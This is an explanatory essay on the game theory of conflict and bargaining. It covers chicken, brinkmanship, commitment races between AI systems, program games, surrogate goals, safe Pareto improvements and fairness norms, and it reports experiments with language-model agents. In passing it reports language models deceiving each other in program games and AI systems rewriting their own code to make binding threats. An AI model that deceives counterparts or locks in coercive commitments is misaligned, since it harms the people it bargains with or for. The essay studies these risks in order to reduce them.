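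Moderate errors do much less harm. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and colleagues, 61 percent of experienced subjects opened by cooperating when one signal in ten was wrong, compared with 65 percent when information was perfect. People adapt to the noise by becoming more lenient, for instance by waiting for two or three bad signals in a row before they retaliate. A repeated interaction is often not a true dilemma even when the players observe it imperfectly, though it is one if nobody can observe it at all.

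The threat of retaliation also fails to deter defection when a single defection would leave the victim too weak to respond. Fearon gives the example of factions that agree to share power after a civil war. A faction that seizes the state can permanently weaken the others, so they cannot deter it by threatening to retaliate later, no matter how long they all expect to live in the same country.

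## What changes when the worst outcome is that neither side yields?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliating is easy because defecting is the best reply to someone who keeps defecting. In chicken, a driver who retaliates by also refusing to swerve causes a crash and suffers it too, so the threat is hard to believe. Much of the theory of chicken concerns how players make such threats believable, and what happens when both players do so.

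### Why a costlier crash can mean fewer crashes

In the mixed equilibrium of the game used so far (T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0), the drivers crash in a quarter of their encounters. Suppose the payoff from a crash, P, falls to −8 for each driver. If Column swerves with probability *q*, Row gets 2*q* + (1 − *q*) on average by swerving and 3*q* − 8(1 − *q*) by driving on. The two are equal when *q* is 0.9. Each driver now drives on only one time in ten, they crash once in a hundred encounters, and each gets 1.9 on average.

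In general, each player drives on with probability (T − R)/[(T − R) + (S − P)]:

| P | Each drives on | They crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.5 |
| −1 | 33% | 11% | 1.67 |
| −8 | 10% | 1% | 1.9 |
| −98 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.99 |

Row will randomize only if both moves pay the same. A costlier crash makes driving on less attractive to Row, so Column must swerve more often to restore the balance, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Since a crash needs two drivers who drive on, its probability is the square of the probability that either one does. Between the last two rows of the table, the damage grows about twelvefold and crashes become a hundred times rarer. (In the biologists' hawk-dove version, the 10 percent is the share of a population that always fights.)

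Nothing in the game forces the drivers into this equilibrium, though. If they still swerved only half the time after the crash became worse, each would average −0.5. Even in equilibrium, Row loses nothing by changing how often it swerves, since its proportions only keep Column indifferent between swerving and driving on. To play this equilibrium, each driver must also know how bad a crash would be for the other. The equilibria in which one particular driver always yields don't change, since nobody crashes in them. And if each driver is more than 90 percent sure that the other will swerve, both will drive on and crash, for a payoff of −8 each.

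### Advice from a mediator

In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described an arrangement, called a *correlated equilibrium*, that can prevent crashes. In the first game, where P is 0, a mediator could pick one of three outcomes at random, with equal chances: both swerve, only Row swerves, or only Column swerves. The mediator would then privately tell each driver what to do. If Row hears "drive on", Column must have heard "swerve", so Row does best to obey and gets 3. If Row hears "swerve", there is an even chance that Column heard the same. Row then expects 1.5 from either move and has no reason to disobey. The drivers never crash, and each averages 2 instead of 1.5.

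With these payoffs, a public coin toss to decide who yields would also give each driver an average of 2, because the total is 4 whenever they avoid a crash. Private advice also lets the mediator have both swerve, which wouldn't work publicly because a driver who knew the other would swerve would go straight. This option matters more when the crash is worse. With P at −8, a driver told to swerve will obey if the chance that the other is also swerving is at most 90 percent. The mediator can then have both swerve 82 percent of the time instead of a third, and each driver seldom has to settle for 1.

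The drivers still have to accept the mediator. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if both players expect the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss as an improvement. The toss gives each player an average of 2, but each expects 3. Asking the players what they expect doesn't help, because each has a reason to claim that it expects to win.

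### Commitment and brinkmanship

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* gave the classic account of how to win such a contest. A player gains by giving up the option to yield, if the other player sees this in time to respond. In the usual illustration, a driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver can now choose only between swerving, for a payoff of 1, and crashing. The worse the crash would be, the more certain the other driver is to swerve.

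Both drivers can reason this way. Suppose that each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to throw out the wheel. If only one does, the other sees it and swerves. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium. With P at −8, the payoffs are:

| | Column keeps the wheel | Column throws it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps the wheel** | 1.9, 1.9 | 1, 3 |
| **Row throws it out** | 3, 1 | −8, −8 |

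Each driver would like to be the only one who can commit. When both can, choosing whether to throw out the wheel is itself a game of chicken, played before the original one. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver throws out the wheel 11 percent of the time. They crash if both do so, or if neither does and both drive straight. Overall, crashes rise from 1 to 2 percent of encounters, and each driver's average payoff falls from 1.9 to 1.8. With P at 0, the damage is greater, with crashes rising from 25 to 40 percent and average payoffs falling from 1.5 to 1.2.

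A player who can't credibly threaten a deliberate crash can still raise the risk of an accidental one, for example by driving faster. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". It is the basis of *brinkmanship*, in which each side lets a shared risk grow until one of them can't bear it, and it became a standard way to think about nuclear crises. Suppose a driver is sure that the other will give way in the next second. Yielding now brings 1, while holding out brings 3 if they don't crash first and P if they do. If P is 0, holding out is worthwhile when the risk of a crash is below 67 percent. If P is −8, the limit falls to 18 percent. Smaller risks therefore work as threats when the disaster would be worse.

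### Commitment races between AI systems

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even one made in bad faith, and makes threats whenever it expects them to work. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms, so each wants to commit as early as possible. But an agent that commits early knows less about the other agent and has thought less about what it is committing to.

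An agent commits "first" here if it has not yet learned of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to always punish bullying, but their rules for what counts as a fair demand differ slightly. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and neither can back down.

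Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni have studied such failures at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group that treats them as a possible cause of catastrophic conflict. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may bind their successors before either learns what the other has done.

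Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee the disaster may not wait, because each gains by committing before the other does, although they would collectively benefit from waiting. Whether they race to commit depends heavily on the stakes. In the wheel-throwing game with P at −8, throwing out the wheel benefits only a driver who is at least 89 percent sure that the other has kept theirs, so fear of a clash can outweigh the incentive to commit first.

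A second objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system might bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that its commitments would be easier to believe. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. People do make such threats and fight such battles under anarchy, and Kokotajlo wants AI systems to do better than people.

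Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent would adopt a policy that makes threats against it unprofitable, for instance by refusing unfair demands often enough. This deters a threatener who knows about the policy, but it does not help against one who committed earlier, assuming the victim would give in.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem. Agents of a certain kind have a reason to commit too soon, but nobody knows whether advanced AI systems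 will be of that kind.

A waiting period before commitments become binding would let both sides withdraw if their commitments clashed, although they could then race to confirm first. Researchers have worked more on commitments that depend on what the other side does.

### Agents that can read each other's code

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game. The simplest example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

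The same method works in chicken, with a program that swerves for an exact copy of itself and drives straight against any other program. But if two drivers submit differently worded versions, neither program swerves and they crash. Programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate are less sensitive to wording, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that Andrew Critch extended this proof-based approach to agents with limited computing power.

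A deeper difficulty is that being able to read code does not tell the players which equilibrium to aim for, because program games also have a folk theorem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) cites Moshe Tennenholtz's proof that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others can hold it to. In chicken that minimum is 1, so an outcome that gives one driver 3 and the other 1 is as stable as one that gives them 2 each.

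*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how two sides can both refuse to yield when each makes the best choice given a mistaken belief about the other. Two people send AI assistants to schedule a meeting. The first prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2, and if the assistants pick different slots there is no meeting. Each person thinks the other has probably submitted a flexible program, which holds out for its owner's slot but gives way to a program that never yields. The best reply to a flexible program is one that never yields, so both people submit one and they never meet.

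Transparency also makes threats more credible. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that agents who can verify each other's code may find both aggressive and cooperative commitments more attractive. Experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gave programs partial information about each other, and more transparency led to more cooperation. These programs are far simpler than large neural networks, whose code reveals little about what they will do. Language models have already played games in which they read each other's programs, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports that they sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived.

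### Surrogate goals

Another approach leaves the threats in place but makes them harmless when carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose Alice can threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob has an AI agent that handles such threats, and he gives it a *surrogate goal* in advance. The agent is to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and Alice carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing. Alice has no reason to object, since her bargaining position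 is as strong as before.

The agent has to treat the two threats alike, and Alice has to believe that it does. If it ignores the threat to burn money, she will go back to advertisements. But if it treats the two threats exactly alike, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so Bob might make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. This is risky if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal.

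Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat the two threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or else it will spread damaging rumours. The researchers compared three main methods:

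- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation in a fresh context.

The fresh context matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. Fine-tuning matched the two responses most closely, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the prompt did much worse. When also tested on 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9.

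The models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. By default, even the strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The models could only give in or refuse, and no opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be made to respond as required, but it does not show that a threatener would believe this and switch threats.

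### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the general idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it, and whether to send an army or only a political leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives will choose armies. What remains is a game of chicken:

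| | With armies | With leaders only | What the representatives are told to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | 1 each | −3 each |
| Only one demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Each country then signs instructions telling its representative to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war, provided that the other country does the same. The representatives now face the same game under different labels, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now clash over the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3, while every other outcome is unchanged.

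In the mixed equilibrium, each side makes the demand a quarter of the time, so war occurs in one case out of sixteen and each country gets an average payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. If the countries disarmed without telling their representatives to fear a clash, both representatives would make the demand and each country would get 1 for certain. But a country that expected to get 2 because its rival would back down would refuse to disarm on those terms. Under the new instructions, the representatives still fear a clash and remain cautious, so each country keeps whatever chance it had of winning.

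The argument assumes that representatives ignore options that are always worse, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The first assumption can fail if the representatives can make further commitments of their own. Labels and context can undermine the second, as focal points show. Finding an improvement can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) finds that some cases are easy and others hard for commitments that others can verify afterwards.

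Ordinary chicken lacks the desert game's spare options. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outside bettor. In the game with P at −8, the drivers write down their moves instead of making them. If both write "drive on", they both swerve but pay the bettor 20 between them, which leaves each with −8, the same as in a crash. The bettor pays them a fixed price in advance for this arrangement. A bettor who expects a crash 1 percent of the time would pay up to 0.2, which raises each driver's average from 1.9 to 2. The scheme requires that the drivers can pay any sum they may owe, that they don't learn the price before they choose, and that the bettor has no influence over their moves.

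Making conflict less harmful could encourage both sides to demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. DiGiovanni expects parties to agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't have this effect, but considers the exact condition an open question. He thinks powerful AI systems will probably work all this out for themselves, but that people or earlier systems might first lock in commitments that rule out such improvements.

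There may also be several possible improvements, with each side preferring a different one. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements more common but also tended to increase conflict over which one to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever improvement the other demands, since most improvements would still remove the worst outcome.

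DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require a player to be so compliant. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides held to their original demands. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes its owner would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's list. The programs then choose an outcome that appears on both lists, or keep the original result if there is none. Under certain assumptions, a player loses nothing by listing enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, this guarantee means the two people always meet.

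The guarantee depends crucially on each player being certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The players must also know each other's payoffs and be able to read each other's code exactly. Even then, the guarantee covers only a minimum payoff. In the game of chicken with P at −8, each driver is assured of 1, the payoff for yielding, instead of −8. The drivers can still disagree over everything above that and miss the 2 each they would get if both swerved.

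## By what rule can agents choose among several good agreements?

Two parties who have avoided open conflict still have to pick one agreement out of several. They can fail at this even if neither is greedy, because each may sincerely hold a different view of what is fair. A lopsided battle of the sexes is enough to cause the problem:

| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
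| **Row picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria. A utilitarian adds up the payoffs and chooses A, since 4 + 1 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 4. An egalitarian maximizes the smaller payoff and chooses B, where it is 2 instead of 1. John Nash proposed multiplying the payoffs. A and B then both score 4, but choosing between them by a coin toss that both players can see gives Row 3 and Column 1.5 on average, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Even odds are best because if the players choose A with probability *x*, the product is (2 + 2*x*)(2 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is one half.

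*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses this game to illustrate *normative disagreement*, in which agents follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. If Row's AI system is utilitarian and Column's is egalitarian, Row picks A, Column picks B and both get nothing.

### Four bargaining solutions

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome from any set of feasible payoffs. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the players' average payoffs, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what they get if they fail to agree, which is 0 here. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the most that each could get from any agreement, here 4 and 2. The four best-known solutions choose the Pareto-optimal outcome that meets these conditions:

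| Solution | Condition | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (*V*₁ − *d*₁)(*V*₂ − *d*₂) is as large as possible | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (*V*₁ − *d*₁)/(*V*₂ − *d*₂) = (*M*₁ − *d*₁)/(*M*₂ − *d*₂) | 3, 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of *V*₁ − *d*₁ and *V*₂ − *d*₂ is as large as possible | 2, 2 |
| Utilitarian | *V*₁ + *V*₂ is as large as possible | 4, 1 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the best each could hope for, which is three quarters in this game. It matches the Nash solution here, but the two often differ.

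All four solutions are also *impartial*, meaning that it makes no difference which player is called Row. They differ on three other axioms:

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one player's payoffs changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing an option that the rule did not choose changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improving an option never makes a player worse off | No | In part | Yes | No |

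The case for the first axiom is that payoffs have no common unit. Suppose we measure Column's payoffs in units a third as large, so that A gives 4 and 3, and B gives 2 and 6. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the utilitarian solution is now B. The egalitarian solution becomes a lottery that selects A with probability 4/5 and gives each player an expected payoff of 3.6. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are still the coin toss. Anyone who uses the utilitarian or egalitarian rule has to claim that one player's gains can be compared with another's.

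Game theorists call the second axiom *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose a new law stops Row from averaging more than 3. The coin toss is still available and is still Nash's solution. But the most Row can hope for has fallen from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 2.57 for Row and 1.71 for Column. Theorists disagree about whether this shift is a defect. The philosopher David Gauthier argued against the axiom in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), and it seems reasonable that a bargainer with less to hope for should have a weaker claim.

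If Row's payoff from A rises to 6 and nothing else changes, Column's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25 under Nash's solution and to 1.43 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, so both violate the third axiom. Stastny and colleagues credit Kalai-Smorodinsky with satisfying this axiom, but it guarantees only that a player does not lose when more becomes available to that player and the other's highest possible payoff stays the same. The utilitarian rule can cause a larger loss. If A had been worth only 2.5 to Row, the rule would have chosen B, and raising that 2.5 to 4 would switch the choice to A and halve Column's payoff.

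Nash proved that only his solution is Pareto-optimal and impartial and satisfies the first two axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms singles out theirs. Two parties can therefore use the axioms to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle it. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) points out that rational players who take turns making offers converge on Nash's solution, which gives it some support of another kind.

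### Symmetry and focal points

The problem hardly arises in symmetric games. The battle of the sexes in the first section had two equilibria, one giving the players 3 and 1 and the other giving them 1 and 3. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each player 2 on average. Every impartial rule allows this, since the payoffs are equal, their product is the largest possible, and their total is as high as in any other outcome.

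Impartiality also eliminates some outcomes in asymmetric games. Stastny and colleagues consider a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial rule must rank (1, 11) equal to (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players, so the rule eliminates (1, 11). The same test cannot rank (4, 1) against (2, 2), because neither is better for both players, even if the payoffs in one are swapped.

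People usually reach agreement by noticing what stands out, without using axioms. Standard theory struggles to explain even the easy cases. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden imagines two footballers who have an 11 percent chance of scoring if both go right, a 10 percent chance if both go left and no chance otherwise. Going right is best only if the other player does too, so best-reply reasoning alone doesn't settle which way to go, yet most people find the choice obvious. Schelling's explanation was that players look for a rule that would work if both used it, and use the most obvious one they find.

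Focal points work less well when the players want different things. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Vincent Crawford and colleagues asked people to choose between two options, labelled X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. According to a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, 76 percent chose X when a match always paid $5 each, so two people picked at random would match 64 percent of the time. When X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y paid the reverse, the expected match rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent they would have achieved by each tossing a coin.

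Cues that suggest who owns what are more robust. In another experiment in the review, two people each claimed discs on a board and earned nothing if they claimed the same one. With discs worth 6 and 5, about three quarters of players claimed the disc nearer to their own base. Players earned 65 percent of the available money, compared with 49 percent when neither disc was nearer. With discs worth 10 and 1, the cue made almost no difference. When players had 90 seconds to negotiate, they first avoided waste, then kept the shares as equal as possible, and used position only to decide who got the larger share.

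An equal division can mean equal chances of winning or equal expected winnings, and which one people regard as fair can depend on what they know. Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs divide 100 lottery tickets for a chance to win their own, different prizes. If the prizes are $20 and $5, an even split of the tickets gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a 20–80 split gives $4 each. Nash's solution recommends the even split of tickets whatever the prizes. The pairs tended to choose it when the player with the smaller prize did not know both prizes, and otherwise moved towards equal expected winnings.

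### Agents trained on different principles

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when two companies train AI systems separately and the systems then meet. They compared *self-play*, in which agents meet partners they trained with, and *cross-play*, in which they meet agents from a separate training run. Two of their four environments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, were ordinary dilemmas. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid picking up coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

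The other two environments were asymmetric bargaining problems. One was a repeated version of the game at the start of this section. The other was a new Coin Game with a "cooperation coin", which both agents must step on together, and a "disagreement coin", which only the agent of the same colour can take. The agents earn the most in total if they always take the cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from it. An egalitarian rule lets the other agent sometimes take a disagreement coin.

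The researchers used two learning methods known to produce cooperation. In the first, LOLA, an agent considers how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns, but follows no explicit principle of fairness. The second, a form of tit for tat, trains one policy to maximize a chosen *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for the pair, and another to punish a partner that departs from the first policy. The welfare functions were the utilitarian one and an "inequity-averse" one that subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

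In the dilemmas, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. In the bargaining problems they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA agents also failed in the repeated matrix game because separate runs of the same algorithm had settled on different outcomes, even though nobody had given them different principles.

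The tit-for-tat agents failed in the matrix game because each kept picking its own favourite and could not respond to a partner who did the same. In the new Coin Game, they failed because they mistook each other's idea of fairness for defection and punished it. On a scale where 0 is a complete failure and 1 is the best result under either welfare function, a utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse one scored 0.12. When the two agents swapped principles, the pair scored 0.92, probably because each then held the principle that favoured its partner.

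The proposed remedy is to make agents *norm-adaptive*, so that they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent gets a set of welfare functions it accepts. If its partner seems to be following a different function from the one it is using, the agent draws again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real defection. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent accepted both functions, and 0.91 when the utilitarian agent did. In the matrix game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

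However, an agent that accepts both principles will follow the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so a company has a reason to give its agent a short list of acceptable principles. Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well inflexible agents can do. If Row plays its part of an equilibrium at A while Column plays its part of an equilibrium at B, Row cannot average more than 2. Otherwise Row could gain by switching to its A policy when Column plays for B, and B would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Column cannot average more than 1. Each therefore gets no more than it would have had by giving in. An agent that does better than this against a range of partners is no longer playing an equilibrium, and someone can exploit it.

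The experiments used small networks in simple games. The agents knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers wrote the switching procedure by hand and discarded some training runs that had settled on the wrong outcome. The size of the drop in cross-play is therefore weak evidence about other systems. Its cause is more general, because any method that cooperates by settling on one equilibrium can settle on a different one next time.

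### Whether language models share a sense of fairness

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, which might give them common focal points that Stastny's agents lacked. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. The models matched or beat people when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans.

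Aharon and colleagues also matched two GPT-oss models against recorded human moves in a version of the disc game in which contested discs cost both players money. A "greedy" prompt lowered average payoffs for both the model and the human.

In a repeated game, players can take turns instead of tossing a coin, as people commonly do. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did not alternate with a partner who did, and kept choosing its own preferred option. Among the newer models tested in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination in a repeated battle of the sexes, but Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

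A shared sense of fairness might not survive further training. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews evidence that fairness in models' bargaining comes from their initial training on text and that nothing guarantees it. In one study, fine-tuning a negotiating system to maximize its own reward destroyed its initial fairness. The paper concludes that developers should enforce fairness while the system is running, whatever it was trained to do. Somebody would still have to choose which standard of fairness to enforce.

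*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to testing normative disagreement, since its agents negotiate over resources after being steered towards particular ethical principles. Stronger misalignment led to stronger correction, with agents contesting the allocation until it improved. Stastny and colleagues also suggested talking about principles as one remedy for future agents. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes that AI negotiators make commitments to each other in terms of values, without having to reveal their source code or exact payoffs. A partner would then need a way to check that the commitment is sincere.

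### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a rule for agents who disagree about fairness and do not trust each other's motives. An agent can accept less than it considers fair, but only if the other agent also gets less than it would have under the deal the first considers fair. The LessWrong post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives an example in which two agents get 8 each if they never cooperate. The first thinks a fair deal would give them 12 each, while the second thinks it would give 11 to the first and 13 to itself. If the first agent accepts the second's deal, everyone has a reason to claim a skewed idea of fairness. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second then gets less than 12. Both get less than they would under either fair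 deal, but more than 8.

The same idea works in the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers to divide 10 units and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the units in front of it should accept any positive offer, but then it will never get more than 1. A responder who refuses everything below 5 gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely thinks 4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests accepting an offer *q* below 5 with probability

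[5/(10 − *q*)]^1.01.

Without the exponent, a proposer would expect exactly 5 from any such offer. The exponent makes unfair offers slightly unprofitable. The last two columns show how often people accept each offer, in one set of results that Yudkowsky cites:

| Offer | Rule accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | People accept | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
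| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 20% | 1.80 |

A proposer who thinks a 6–4 split is fair still gets a deal five times in six. The closer the two players' ideas of fairness are, the less they lose, and an offer of 4.99 almost always succeeds. People punish low offers much more severely than the rule requires, but not always. For example, 92 percent of subjects who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted an offer of 4, so a proposer facing them would expect 5.52 from offering 4 and only 4.95 from offering 5. People are also far more willing to accept 2 when they know the proposer was not allowed to offer more.

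The rule does not define fairness. Yudkowsky mentions the Shapley value, a way of dividing gains among members of a group, as one possible source of the 5. The original post supposes that a "magical" definition exists and acknowledges that payoffs without a common unit have no natural even split. Nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice, though *Cooperative Oracles* restates the idea mathematically by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

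A commenter on the original post proposed a less wasteful alternative, in which each player gets the share that the other considers fair for them. In the game at the start of this section, a utilitarian Row thinks Column should get 1 and an egalitarian Column thinks Row should get 2, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. These payoffs are the highest average that the two inflexible agents could achieve in the analysis by Stastny and colleagues, and they match the minimum that renegotiating programs could guarantee in the last section. Another commenter objected that Row then has no reason to care how much Column gets, so any slight malice or error would hurt Column. Yudkowsky's small penalty removes that problem, and the two proposals converge as the penalty shrinks to zero.

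Repeated offers are harder to handle. If a responder who has refused an offer of 1 will still accept 5, a proposer can open with 1, which succeeds 55 percent of the time, and offer 5 if it fails. The proposer then gets about 7.2 on average and the responder gets 2.8. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, its author recommends always refusing an opening offer, explaining the rule, and applying it only to a final offer. A reader replied that people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons, such as having learned more about what the goods are worth, and that an agent who treats every second offer as a trick will miss those deals. The discussion did not produce a strategy that both guards against the trick and accepts offers improved for good reasons.

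### Private information

All these rules assume the players know each other's payoffs. If they don't, they can gain by lying. Suppose Row and Column agree to use Nash's solution, but Column claims that A is worth only 0.5 to it instead of 1. The solution now picks A one time in six instead of half the time, which raises Column's true average from 1.5 to 1.83. According to Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome and also remove the incentive to misstate one's payoffs. Yudkowsky's rule, a response to that proof, gives up a little efficiency to keep the incentives sound.

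Bargains can fail even when nobody disagrees about fairness. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when either might value it more. They proved that no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen unless somebody subsidizes it or forces people to take part, because the buyer gains by understating the item's value and the seller by overstating it. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. That loses 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the lost trades are the least valuable.

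Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, applied similar reasoning to states. War is costly, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each state 10. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so any settlement that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both.

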